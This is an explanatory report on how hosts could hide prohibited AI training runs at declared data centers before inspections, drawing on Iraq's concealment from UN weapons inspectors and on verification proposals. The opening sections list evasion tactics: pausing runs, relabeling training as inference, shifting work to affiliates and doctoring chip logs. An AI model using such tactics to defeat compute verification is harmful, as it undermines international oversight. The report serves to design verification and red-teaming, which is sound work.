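# Concealment at Declared AI Facilities Ahead of Inspections

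## Declared AI facilities, routine inspections and the problem of advance notice

Governments that agree to limit the training of AI models will need a way to check each other's compliance, and researchers often propose sending inspectors to the data centers that each state has declared. A declared facility is a site whose location, equipment and use the host has reported under the agreement. "Host" here means both the state under inspection and the company that runs the site. A host that is breaking the rules may try to make the site look compliant during the visit, as Iraq did at its weapons sites when United Nations inspectors came in the 1990s.

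Suppose a host has declared a data center with 20,000 AI chips as inference-only, meaning that it runs finished models for customers and trains nothing, but half of the chips are three weeks into a prohibited training run. On Monday morning the inspectorate announces a visit for Thursday morning, which gives the host 72 hours to conceal the run.

### What the inspectors would find in the building

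An AI data center is a building, or part of one, filled with racks of servers. Each server holds several AI chips, such as NVIDIA's H100 or Google's TPU, which are processors built for training or running large models. Fast network links join the chips so that thousands can work on one job. The rest of the building is mostly storage, power supply and cooling.

A model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. In training, the chips run data through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, calculate how each weight should change to reduce the error, and update the weights. They repeat this many times, exchanging results as they go. In inference, the finished model answers users' questions and its weights do not change. The same chips can do either job, so nobody can tell which one a rack is doing by looking at it.

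Developers save checkpoints during training because hardware fails. A checkpoint is a copy of the model and its training state from which a stopped run can resume. At roughly a dozen bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights takes up about 12 terabytes. That fits on a few disk drives, which are small compared with the hardware used to train the model.

A declaration would describe a facility in a form that inspectors could check. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that AI chips carry unique identifiers, which inspectors would compare with the declared inventory. It also suggests activity logs on the chips, so that inspectors could compare declared purposes with actual use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that data center operators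 record the chips they own and the chips' locations in a central registry. Inspectors would then look for a random sample of the chips registered at the site.

Sampling works well for detecting missing chips. If a fraction *f* of the declared chips is missing and inspectors look for *n* of them chosen at random, their chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 5 percent of the chips gone, a sample of 60 reveals a missing chip about 95 percent of the time. But if the host returns the chips before the visit, no sample, however large, will reveal that they were gone. Sampling the declared chips also can't detect undeclared ones in a room that the inspectors do not enter.

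What the inspectors are looking for depends on the rule. Wasil and colleagues' examples include:

- a cap on the computation that goes into one training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer
- a ban on training runs that have no license
- a limit on the computing capacity of a single data center, or on its networking.

The capacity limit is the easiest to check in person, since inspectors can count chips. The other two concern how the chips have been used, and Wasil and colleagues think data center inspections would probably need some form of on-chip activity log to detect an unauthorized run.

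A cap on training compute is awkward because a large run can stay under it for weeks. The largest runs of 2024 used around 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which a training run might use 40 percent, so ten thousand of them would need about 29 days to reach 10²⁵. If the agreement in the opening case set its cap there, the run would have been going for three weeks when the inspection was announced and would still be under the cap. If the operator hid nothing, an inspection of the chips would instead reveal a false declaration, since the site was supposed to do no training.

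### No inspection agreement yet

As of early December 2026, no agreement in force appears to give inspectors a right to enter AI data centers and check what the chips are doing. The United States and China are still at the stage of talks. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). According to the two governments' wording, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), this covers an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) added in November that the two sides would share testing methods.

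Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen. Trump afterwards spoke of "joint guardrails", and China's record of the meeting added little detail (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). The most specific outcome was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's announcement that the two leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The reported terms do not include a right to visit data centers.

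Six technology companies signed a one-page accord at the White House on September 29. It calls for partnerships with outside auditors but states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). An auditor working in partnership with a company under a voluntary accord is also very different from a foreign inspector with a legal right of entry. Prospects for a global agreement looked uneven that month. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that the US government saw no need for global controls, while China was not opposed to oversight within a UN framework.

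There are no AI inspections to study, so evidence on concealment has to come from weapons inspections, proposals, and experiments on chips and workloads.

### Notice period and restoration time

Two lengths of time settle a good deal. The notice period runs from the moment the host learns of a visit to the moment the inspectors see the thing they came to check. It can begin before the official announcement, if the host gets early word, and it continues through any delay at the gate. The restoration time is how long the host needs to make a non-compliant site look compliant. Concealment succeeds when

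> restoration time < notice period, *and* nothing recorded between visits contradicts what the inspectors see.

Restoration time depends on what the inspectors check as much as on the violation. If on Thursday they only check the chips against a list of identifiers, the host in the opening case needs no time to prepare, because every declared chip is in its rack and this check cannot reveal the training run. The inspectors could arrive unannounced and still miss it. If they may also see what is running on the chips at that moment, the host has to replace the run with something innocent, which takes a few hours. If they may read a month of trustworthy activity logs, the host also has to alter the logs. If it cannot do that within three days, the inspectors will catch the violation.

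The type of inspection mostly affects the notice period. In a routine inspection, inspectors use a standing right to check a declaration and need no suspicion. In a challenge inspection, they demand a visit because of a specific suspicion, often at a place the host never declared. Wasil and colleagues model challenge inspections on those of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose rules allow them at short notice. They also describe continuous monitoring, with inspectors on site at all times, which cuts the notice period to nearly zero for anything the inspectors can see.

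The long gaps between routine visits are a further weakness. Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent New START, the US–Russian nuclear arms treaty, which allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year. If an AI agreement used the same quota and a state declared 50 data centers, inspectors would visit each one about once every 33 months. Many 29-day runs could start and finish in that gap without anyone having to hide anything on the day of a visit, which is why the condition about records matters so much. Scher and Thiergart also worry that routine visits might be too infrequent to detect the movement and use of chips, and they propose adding security cameras and perimeter controls.

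Other records could come from devices or from people. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out six sources of evidence:

- security features built into the chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors for physical signals such as power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

Such devices would allow compute accounting, which means checking that declared and verified jobs use up enough of a site's chip-hours to leave too few for a violation. The human sources can still help if a host restores a machine room in an afternoon, because the engineers who did the work will remember it.

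Baker and colleagues expect that a host will be able to circumvent the device-based layers until there is substantial progress in research and infrastructure. Whistleblower programs and interviews need much less preparation, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. An agreement signed next year would therefore rely heavily on visits, whistleblowers and interviews, and the length of the notice period would matter more than it might when better devices are available.

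Scher and Thiergart assume that the host is a capable state, willing to spend perhaps billions of dollars on evasion. They want verification and enforcement to make a violation orders of magnitude harder, for instance by making a prohibited run take more than a hundred times as long. A visit that only sets the host's training back by a few days falls far short of that standard, though Scher and Thiergart allow that weaker measures can still be useful in combination.

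### Four tactics and how long they take

A host with a declared site has four main ways to prepare for a visit:

- It can move chips, taking undeclared ones out of the building or bringing declared ones back from wherever they have been working.
- It can pause the training run, save a checkpoint, give the chips permitted work and resume when the inspectors have gone.
- It can shift the work to an affiliated site, such as a partner's data center, that the inspectors are not visiting.
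- It can relabel the training as inference and leave it running.

Relabeling takes the least time after notice arrives, because the host will have prepared the false description long before. Pausing work is also quick because it is a software change, and three days is ample. Moving work to another site takes little longer if that site already has suitable chips ready. If no such site exists, the host could not build one within any realistic notice period.

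Moving chips out of a facility is a slow way to hide a violation. To remove 2,000 chips, at eight per server, workers would have to disconnect 250 servers weighing over 100 kilograms each, carry them out, load them onto trucks, and later put them back. A large crew might manage this in three days, but it would be harder to do without being seen by a gate camera or a satellite. The announced visit in the opening case is therefore reasonably good at detecting excess chips in the building, but poor at detecting the use of permitted chips for a forbidden purpose.

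### Secret sites are a separate problem

All four tactics assume that inspectors know where the site is. A state could also build a data center and never declare it. Baker and colleagues treat accounting for the use of known AI data centers as a separate task from verifying that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. At a declared site, inspectors have a baseline to compare with what they see, and they may be able to leave instruments behind. The host has to make the site match its declaration when inspectors visit, whereas a host with a secret site has to keep anyone from finding it.

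Scher and Thiergart doubt that searching for secret data centers could be the basis of a verification regime. They think it might work for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips, but that smaller sites would be too easy to hide. They would rather track the chips from the factory onward. Fewer than 20 plants make the cutting-edge ones. The millions of chips that already exist would be harder to account for, because no central body has tracked them.

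Concealment at declared sites and the use of secret sites can overlap. Chips removed from a declared site before a visit have to go somewhere, which may be an undeclared site. A suspected secret site can also become the target of a challenge inspection, and its operators then have a notice period too.

### What researchers have listed so far

Wasil and colleagues give examples of how a state might evade each of their verification methods. For data center inspections, they list "Concealing unauthorized hardware, doctoring logs". Hiding hardware makes the count wrong on the day of the visit, and doctoring logs removes the record that would contradict a restored site, so the examples address both parts of the condition for successful concealment. For inspections of AI developers, they mention doing the work in an organization that is not registered as a developer, which resembles the use of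 affiliates. They do not list pausing a run for the visit or relabeling it as inference, although either might require doctored logs. They also do not estimate how long a technique takes, what it costs or how often it would work.

They did propose red-teaming as a way to find out more. Researchers play the cheating state and look for ways to hide a training run or a data center, then switch sides and look for verification methods that would catch the cheating, then switch back and try to beat those methods. In the opening case, the exercise might start with the host pausing its run on Monday afternoon. The inspectors' side asks for a month of chip logs, and the host's side hands over altered ones. The inspectors' side then compares the logs with readings from a power meter that the host does not control, and the host's side looks for a way to beat that check.

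## How Iraq hid weapons work from inspectors, 1991–1998

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq, much like the host in the opening case, was doing secret work at a declared site, the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre south of Baghdad. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came twice a year to check the nuclear material that Iraq had declared under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), they visited two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage facility, which together took up little more than a quarter of the site. Thorne, who led one of the post-war inspection teams, recalls years of press speculation about secret work in Iraq but no hard information.

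Iraq was also learning to enrich uranium in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* describes three large buildings for one method, gaseous diffusion, and others for electromagnetic separation. An electromagnetic separator, or calutron, sends a beam of uranium ions through a magnetic field. The heavier ions follow a slightly wider curve, so the two isotopes can be collected in different places. The paths differ in radius by only about 0.6 percent, and the machines need huge magnets. Iraq later told inspectors that it had made 640 grams of enriched uranium at Tuwaitha, averaging 7.2 percent uranium-235, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*. This was still laboratory work, since a weapon takes many kilograms at around 90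 percent, but inspectors had missed all of it on their twice-yearly visits.

Iraq had even irradiated material in one of the declared reactors and extracted plutonium from it. *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of IAEA reports by the Federation of American Scientists, describes three rounds of extraction, which yielded about five grams.

The IAEA could be entirely right about the declared material and still miss a weapons program on the same site. One large clue at Tuwaitha was the electricity supply to Building 80. The IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991) records that inspectors who entered the building in May 1991 found a 7.4-megawatt supply, far too big for the building's size and stated purpose. Such a mismatch would be less useful at an AI site, because a large inference center legitimately needs about as much power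 as a training center.

### Abu Ghraib and Fallujah, June 1991

On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs and its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometers. The IAEA handled the nuclear program, while a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest and assisted the IAEA. In its first declaration, on 18 April, Iraq denied having any material usable in nuclear weapons. In its second, on 27 April, it admitted having some but left out every enrichment plant.

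The first IAEA team arrived in mid-May and found the suspect buildings at Tuwaitha bare. Some showed signs of further wrecking after the wartime bombing, and debris from elsewhere covered traces of earlier activity. As soon as the team left, according to Thorne, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs they had buried just outside the site. The discs were calutron magnets.

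A second team came on 22 June, knowing that Iraq had moved the equipment to an army barracks at Abu Ghraib, west of Baghdad. Iraqi officials refused the inspectors entry on 23 and 25 June and let them in on 26 June, after the equipment had disappeared. At the Security Council that evening, the American representative said that Iraqi crews had been "frantically removing the equipment" while officials kept the inspectors out. At one point the team had to step aside so that heavy moving equipment could get in. The UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Ninety-Fifth Meeting* (1991) records the French representative's complaint that four days had been lost.

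By keeping the inspectors out at the gate, Iraq extended the notice period to three days, the same as in the opening case. That was long enough to remove some very heavy machinery. But members of the team had already seen objects at the barracks, and the refusals confirmed that Iraq had something to hide there.

Within two days the inspectors had traced the equipment again. On 28 June they arrived at a military transport base at Fallujah without telling Iraq where they were going. Soldiers refused them entry. During the argument, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back exit. Two others drove after it and caught up with nearly a hundred heavy vehicles. Iraq had loaded them in such a hurry that much of the equipment was uncovered, and several vehicles had stalled. The acting chief inspector had asked that nothing move until the inspection was over. The soldiers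 ignored him and fired into the air when inspectors tried to photograph the loaded vehicles, according to the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1991), but the inspectors still got their photographs.

Nine days later, on 7 July, Iraq changed its story and gave the inspectors a declaration covering electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical enrichment. It also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. By its own later account, it had set up a high-level committee under Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz on 30 June to decide what to do about the weapons and materials it had kept. Most of the enrichment equipment was buried at scattered sites in the desert. Iraqis had tried to blow up some of the magnets, but the metal was too thick.

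This confession was still incomplete. Iraq denied until 21 October that its Al Atheer plant had anything to do with nuclear weapons, and admitted the connection only after inspectors had seized documents in Baghdad that described the work.

### Instructions for disguising a plant

Al Atheer also supplied the best written evidence of how Iraq prepared its sites. In 1995 UNSCOM obtained a report on the plant's work that described its response to instructions from a high-level committee in April 1991. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), which contains the Commission's last full account of Iraqi obstruction, lists what the plant had to do:

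- remove evidence of its real work
- take documents to hiding places
- alter the buildings to disguise their purpose
- prepare cover stories
- hold mock inspections.

The instructions probably date from 4 April 1991. UNSCOM's briefing of June 1998, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Concealment* (2008), gives that as the document's date, but the 1999 account gives the document's title as a report on achievements up to 7 June 1991. If the instructions date from 4 April, they went out one day after the Council adopted Resolution 687 and two days before Iraq formally accepted it, and Iraq was rehearsing for inspections about six weeks before the first inspectors arrived.

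Physical alterations could backfire. After the first IAEA visit to Tuwaitha, Iraqi crews flattened Buildings 80 and 85 and cleared the ground with what the IAEA called inexplicable care. Bombs had damaged many buildings there, so the extra work on these two drew the inspectors' attention. At Al Hamath, just outside the main compound, the inspectors found two undamaged buildings that Iraq had stripped, even removing sections of the concrete floor. An Iraqi officer said the place was for truck maintenance, and later that it was a machine shop. Neither use explained a power supply of more than a megawatt with a large water-cooling system. Two big travelling cranes also remained, one marked with the name of the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission and one strongly magnetized. The team concluded that Iraq had tested magnets in the buildings.

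Operators of a data center could replace a training run with inference without tearing up a floor or leaving a magnetized crane behind. They would need the documents and cover stories on the Al Atheer list, and some practice, but little of the demolition.

### Secret destruction and the trucks at Al Alam

In the summer of 1991, after the photographs at Fallujah, Iraq secretly destroyed much of what it had kept back, although Resolution 687 required it to do this under international supervision. Iraq told nobody until March 1992, and later said it had kept no written or visual record. Richard Butler, then UNSCOM's chairman, showed in *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation to the UN Security Council* (1998) how much Iraq had withheld from its 1991 declarations.

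| | Declared to UNSCOM | Kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Operational missiles | 48 | 85 |
| Conventional missile warheads | 18 | 83 |
| Chemical and biological missile warheads | 30 | 45 |
| Operational launchers | 5 | 9 |
| Chemical weapons, filled and empty | 38,000 | 46,000 |
| Biological weapons | 0 | all |

Secret destruction wrecked the inspectors' arithmetic. They were trying to draw up a material balance for each kind of weapon:

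> still in Iraq = acquired − used − destroyed under supervision − destroyed in secret

Inspectors could count what they had watched Iraq destroy. For what Iraq said it had destroyed without inspectors present, they had only its word and whatever fragments they could dig up. Iraq would still have anything it falsely claimed to have destroyed.

UNSCOM had trouble with this accounting at Al Alam, a dry riverbed near Tikrit. Iraq said that in July 1991 it had sent ten semi-trailers of missile-engine parts to the area, blown up nine loads at Al Alam and diverted the tenth. Inspectors could account for only 12 of the roughly 100 tonnes that this should have left, according to an UNSCOM briefing excerpted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Missile-Related Issues* (2008). Iraq then said that it had dug up many of the parts in 1992 and melted them. UNSCOM looked for the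 ingots this should have produced, but across five such melting operations it could verify only 50 of an estimated 200 tonnes. Iraq next said that some of the material had gone into rivers and canals.

Aerial photographs showed more than 100 vehicles at Al Alam in the first week of July, though Iraq had declared about ten. According to the James Martin Center's text, the vehicles stayed until 18 July, and the photographs show no destruction there before 22 July. UNSCOM searched government and security offices around Tikrit for records of the movement and found none, but it learned that Special Security convoys could pass through checkpoints without papers.

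The photographs proved that Iraq's account was badly incomplete, but they couldn't show whether the other 90 of the hundred trucks carried missile parts.

In July 1991, Major Izzadin al-Majid of the Special Republican Guard received some of the diverted equipment, including tools and components for Iraq's copy of the Scud missile engine. On orders from above, he hid them at his villa in Abu Ghraib until March 1992, when the Guard moved them elsewhere. UNSCOM learned of this from al-Majid and others who had taken part. Iraq also put 197 pieces of glass equipment for making chemical weapons into shipping containers and moved them around Baghdad until 1996. Because the equipment was moved, inspectors could have visited every one of these places at the wrong time and found nothing.

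Iraq also planted false evidence of weapons destruction. In 1992 it scattered parts of conventional warheads where it claimed to have destroyed 45 chemical and biological warheads, so that the count of remains would match its claim. In 1997 inspectors found pieces of actual chemical and biological warheads at an undeclared location. Iraq said that a farmer had dug them up, carried them a kilometer and reburied them two meters down, but in February 1998 it admitted that the location was a separate destruction site.

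### Watching the inspectors

By 1994 UNSCOM had moved from finding old weapons to monitoring factories and laboratories that could make new ones. Its list eventually covered more than 300 sites. Resident inspectors visited them regularly, some had cameras, and Iraq filed declarations, usually twice a year. An AI agreement's arrangements for declared data centers might look much more like this than like the chases of 1991.

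Iraq responded by tracking the inspectors' movements and trying to predict where they would go and when. UNSCOM had the right to inspect without notice, but it thought Iraq had succeeded in identifying when and where inspections would happen, which often eliminated the risk of discovery. The Commission said an effective system could allow no "sanctuaries in time", meaning periods when the host could be confident that no inspection would come.

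Inspectors often found that sites had been prepared for their arrival. In its account of the 1997 inspections, UNSCOM reports that it regularly found "Missing files, cleansed rooms, purged computers". In March 1996, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank, Iraq kept inspectors out of a site suspected of holding military documents until the next day, and the important documents were gone when the inspectors got in. Aerial photographs taken during other standoffs showed vehicles leaving security compounds, which UNSCOM interpreted as a reaction to its inspections.

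According to a captured document, managers at Al-Farouk, a factory that had made missile launchers, met on 20 February 1993. They agreed that no official papers related to UNSCOM's work would remain at the plant or at any establishment it dealt with. Staff would move some papers to "alternative sites", which Butler took to mean hiding places, and destroy "soiled" ones. They would keep the commercial files. Butler noted that contracts were among the most useful papers for inspectors, because they recorded what Iraq had imported.

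In November 1997, when Iraq was refusing to work with American inspectors, Butler told the Security Council that Iraq had moved equipment out of the cameras' view and that someone appeared to have covered lenses. Iraq said it had moved the equipment because it feared American air strikes. UNSCOM could not quickly test that explanation because it had no inspectors at the sites to look for the equipment.

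Iraq also did forbidden work at monitored sites. In 1993 and 1994, it tried to copy the gyroscopes that guide Scud missiles, using people and facilities that UNSCOM was already monitoring. Iraq could legally build missiles with ranges up to 150 kilometers, which gave it cover because that work used much of the same equipment and many of the same skills. An AI site that is allowed to run inference but not training gives its host similar cover.

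By the end of 1998, UNSCOM believed that a small committee under Saddam Hussein's secretary, Abed Hamid Mahmoud, made the main decisions about concealment. Under the committee, a unit moved and guarded the hidden items, and the Special Security Organization helped run that unit and kept watch on the inspectors. UNSCOM based this view on several informants whose accounts differed in minor details. It had stronger evidence, from photographs and participants' statements, that the security services had moved equipment in 1991.

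### Hussein Kamel and the Haidar farm

In mid-1995 UNSCOM thought its disarmament work on missiles and chemical weapons was nearly finished, and it was considering whether to move both to long-term monitoring. Biological weapons remained unresolved. UNSCOM had told the Council in April that Iraq had not accounted for materials it had acquired for a biological program. In July Iraq admitted to having had an offensive program but still denied putting any agent into weapons.

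On 8 August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's military industry, left the country. Iraq expected him to talk, and within days it admitted that it had filled weapons with biological agents. On 20 August it took UNSCOM's chairman to a chicken farm Kamel owned. The farm, known as Haidar, held about 150 crates of documents on Iraq's weapons programs, including the Al Atheer report.

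Iraq said Kamel had hidden the documents on his own initiative. UNSCOM doubted this, partly because of photographs that Butler later showed to the Council. One from 26 July showed about ten shipping containers at the farm. On 9 August, the day after Kamel left, the containers were gone and trucks were coming and going. By 19 August the trucks were gone too. Iraq said the containers had been there for the annual potato harvest, but photographs from other years showed none. The farm's manager said the Special Security Organization had taken him into custody on 9 August.

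UNSCOM suspected that officials had spent those ten days deciding which papers to hand over and which to keep. Butler admitted that the evidence for this was not conclusive. The suspicion did fit the gaps in the collection, which had no assembly drawings for the Scud, no recipes for chemical agents and nothing from the Ministry of Defense.

The revelations forced UNSCOM to withdraw favorable conclusions it had already reported, which it had reached mostly by taking Iraq's declarations at face value. UNSCOM's 1998 briefing concluded that senior officials had run a concealment program "for over four years without detection by the Commission". That is slightly too hard on the inspectors, who had caught Iraq with the calutrons in 1991 and challenged its biological declarations before Kamel left. But they had missed that the separate lies belonged to one organized effort, and they learned its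 extent through the defection of a member of the ruling family rather than through inspections.

### Iraq's case against the "concealment theory"

Iraq responded at an informal meeting of Security Council members on 2 June 1998. In *Presentation of the Delegation of the Republic of Iraq*, Al-Sahaf, Al-Saadi and al-Qaysi (1998) argued that UNSCOM had become attached to a theory and stopped paying attention to results. Amir Al-Saadi, an adviser to Saddam Hussein, made most of this case. He said that Iraq had handed over everything Kamel had hidden and ordered its people to cooperate. In his account, UNSCOM then set up a section to investigate concealment, which provoked one crisis after another by demanding entry to security and presidential sites.

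Al-Saadi's best argument was that those searches had found nothing. He said that the section had alleged a hidden force of up to 25 missiles with chemical and biological warheads, and perhaps an imported nuclear bomb. Inspectors had searched farms, a church, a monastery and presidential sites because of such claims.

He also argued on technical grounds that a missile force needs engines and launchers, so if inspectors could account for all of those, a few missing warheads or some missing fuel could not make a usable weapon. He said several UNSCOM chief inspectors had accepted this reasoning before the Commission abandoned it. The argument is sensible, because checking the part that a weapon can't do without is often easier than checking everything. The proposals to track AI chips rest on the same idea. But his argument covered only the missiles, and it depended on UNSCOM being right about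 how many engines Iraq had made as well as imported.

UNSCOM answered that the burden of proof lay with Iraq. Resolution 687 required Iraq to disclose and UNSCOM to verify, and only Iraq knew what it had done in 1991. The inspectors also had good reason to distrust Iraq's assurances. For six years Iraq maintained that it had destroyed certain missile launchers in July 1991, and it coached witnesses to support the story. When photographs showed no destruction at the site that month, Iraq changed the date to October. The IAEA was more satisfied on the nuclear side. It had a coherent picture of the old program and saw no sign that Iraq could still make weapons material in useful amounts, though it added that this did not prove Iraq lacked the capacity.

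In July 1998, weeks after Al-Saadi's speech, inspectors at Air Force headquarters found a record of the chemical munitions Iraq had used in its war with Iran. Iraq had long said that no such documents were available. Iraqi officials seized the record from the chief inspector and kept it until late 2002, when Iraq gave it to UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor. Before the seizure, the inspectors had noted figures implying that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it had declared, which left UNSCOM unable to account for those bombs.

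### What the Iraq Survey Group found

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, and the argument stayed unresolved until after the American-led invasion of 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, more than a thousand people from the United States, Britain and Australia, then searched the country, questioned captured officials and read captured files. Charles Duelfer, a former deputy chairman of UNSCOM, led the group when it published its main report in 2004.

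The group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not resumed making them, and that its nuclear weapons program had ended the same year. Iraq also appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, though the group couldn't document all of the destruction. The group found no evidence that Iraq had kept Scud-type missiles. Searchers found a small number of old chemical munitions, but no hidden arsenal and no stockpile to match the 6,000 missing bombs.

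Al-Saadi was mostly right about the weapons, the issue that mattered most to the Security Council. They had been gone for years when he spoke. He was much less right about concealment, because Iraq had hidden documents and equipment on a large scale, and lied about it, well after most of the weapons were destroyed. The Survey Group also judged that Saddam Hussein wanted to be able to restart the programs once sanctions ended. In 2003 Mahdi Obeidi, who had run the centrifuge program, gave American officials parts and drawings that he had buried in his garden about 12 years earlier and that no inspector had found.

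In January 1999, UNSCOM formally said that it could not verify Iraq's claims, and this holds up well. The mistake was to conclude that Iraq still had the weapons because it was hiding something. Iraq had other reasons to clear a room or delay a convoy. It wanted to protect the president and the know-how for future programs, and to avoid admitting earlier lies. The Survey Group added that Saddam was content to let Iran think he might still be armed.

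An emptied room is weak evidence of hidden weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that a host with hidden weapons would empty the room before a visit 90 percent of the time, and that a host with no weapons but other secrets would do so 60 percent of the time. An inspector who starts at even odds and finds the room empty should raise the probability of hidden weapons from 50 percent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 percent. Finding ten more emptied rooms would add little if the host cleared them all under one standing order.

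Iraq destroyed its weapons in 1991 without keeping a record, and it was still under sanctions 12 years later, partly because it couldn't prove it had destroyed them. An AI company could put itself in a similar position by wiping its servers before a foreign inspection. AI companies would have many innocent secrets, so the operator might be hiding a training run, or it might be protecting customers' data or the design of its next model. Wiping the servers would also destroy the records that could clear it.

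## Countermeasures in weapons inspection from 1991

Countermeasures against concealment shorten the notice period, make it harder to move things, or create a record that the host cannot change later. UNSCOM improvised most of its methods in Iraq from 1991. The IAEA then tightened its rules for nuclear sites, partly because of what it had missed at Tuwaitha. The United States and the Soviet Union had separately worked out rules for missiles in the 1980s.

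### No-notice visits

In May 1991 Iraq accepted that inspectors could visit any site, declared or not, without warning. In *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, Tucker (1996) describes how a surprise visit worked, drawing partly on his time as an UNSCOM inspector. The team studied a map of the site made from aerial photographs, then took a roundabout route so that its Iraqi escorts could not guess the destination until the last moment. On arrival the inspectors told the workers to stay until the search was over, while helicopters watched the perimeter.

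Surprise inspections were meant to leave Iraq no time to clear a site, and at first they worked well. In September 1991 an IAEA team found nuclear weapon design papers in a Baghdad building. Iraqi soldiers held the inspectors in the parking lot for four days before letting them leave with the papers.

After 1992, however, inspectors on surprise visits repeatedly found nothing at places where intelligence agencies expected missiles or other banned items. Tucker attributes this partly to Iraqi spying. Iraq bugged the inspectors' hotel rooms and offices, tapped their telephones and placed agents inside UNSCOM's Baghdad organization. When Hussein Kamel met UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, after defecting in 1995, he recognized Ekéus's interpreter as a spy he had planted himself. But Iraq had also destroyed most of its weapons by then, so there was less to find.

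UNSCOM tightened its security with protected rooms, radio call signs and restricted reports. Distance was harder to deal with, because inspectors needed helicopters to reach remote sites and Iraq insisted on 15 hours' notice to stand down its air defenses. UNSCOM asked for clearance over a large block of airspace to disguise the destination, but this still warned anyone with a secret site inside the block. In 1999 UNSCOM proposed extra bases in Mosul and Basrah, which would have put nearly all its listed sites within two hours' reach.

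Surprise visits also achieved little if inspectors looked at the wrong things. UNSCOM's resident missile team made about 350 visits a year, most without notice, but it did not regularly search documents or computers or interview staff. UNSCOM admitted that the team could not be relied on to detect missile design or small-scale prototype work, even at the sites on its list, because site staff would have time to remove the evidence before inspectors arrived. Larger production left more evidence to remove, so inspectors had a fair chance of detecting it eventually. They also had some success at sites not on the list, where in early 1996 they found an undeclared pilot plant for ammonium perchlorate, a missile propellant ingredient.

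### Watching the exits from the air

UNSCOM used aerial surveillance to watch for trucks leaving by the back gate. An American U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance plane, flew for UNSCOM from August 1991, and helicopters joined it in June 1992. UNSCOM chose what the U-2 photographed and kept the film. This was an advantage over satellite pictures, which governments would show only to senior staff and chief inspectors.

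The U-2's film was useful mainly after the event, when it could show that trucks had left during a standoff. A helicopter crew could report a departure as it happened, but only if Iraq let the helicopter fly.

From 2 p.m. on 13 June 1996, Iraq kept UNSCOM inspectors out of two military sites. UNSCOM told Iraq which areas its helicopter would cover the next morning, and Iraq raised no objection. At 8:33 a.m., when the helicopter was near one of the sites, the Iraqi pilot on board refused to allow a flight over it because the site was "sensitive", according to the United Nations' *Report by the Chief Inspector of UNSCOM 150 on the helicopter incident* (1996).

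The same thing happened in August at a site of the Special Republican Guard, which protected the president. Iraq refused an overflight, and at least two vehicles left before the inspectors got in. The inspectors already had questions about earlier truck movements there. Iraq had said the trucks carried concrete pillars that resembled Scud missiles, but it would not let the inspectors see the pillars. The October edition of the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996) gives this account.

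### Cameras, tags and documents

Cameras and tags guard against a host that behaves well on inspection days and misuses its equipment in between. UNSCOM focused on about 50 "check points" in Iraq's missile industry rather than trying to film everything. These were points in production that critical parts had to pass through before anyone could assemble a missile, such as the machine that shaped combustion chambers. By 1999 UNSCOM had 74 cameras at 15 missile sites, mostly trained on these check points, and could send the pictures to a control room in Baghdad. Counting parts at a check point gave UNSCOM an estimate of how many missiles Iraq could have built.

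UNSCOM used tamper-proof tags to check that Iraq was not modifying its permitted missiles. Up to three times a year, it chose as many as 10 percent of the tagged missiles and gave Iraq the list ten days ahead. Iraq then presented those missiles at a place of its own choosing. The long notice did little harm because Iraq could not modify a missile without disturbing the tag and, if the tag was as good as UNSCOM believed, could not repair the tag however long it had. UNSCOM made 14 of these checks and found no prohibited modifications.

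The scheme had two weaknesses. Checking 30 percent of the missiles a year, UNSCOM thought it might need up to three years to find a small number of modified ones. The scheme also covered only tagged missiles, and UNSCOM had not tagged the SA-2, an air-defense missile, out of respect for Iraq's security concerns. In 1995 Iraq disclosed that it had secretly been converting SA-2s for use against ground targets, and UNSCOM tagged them the next year.

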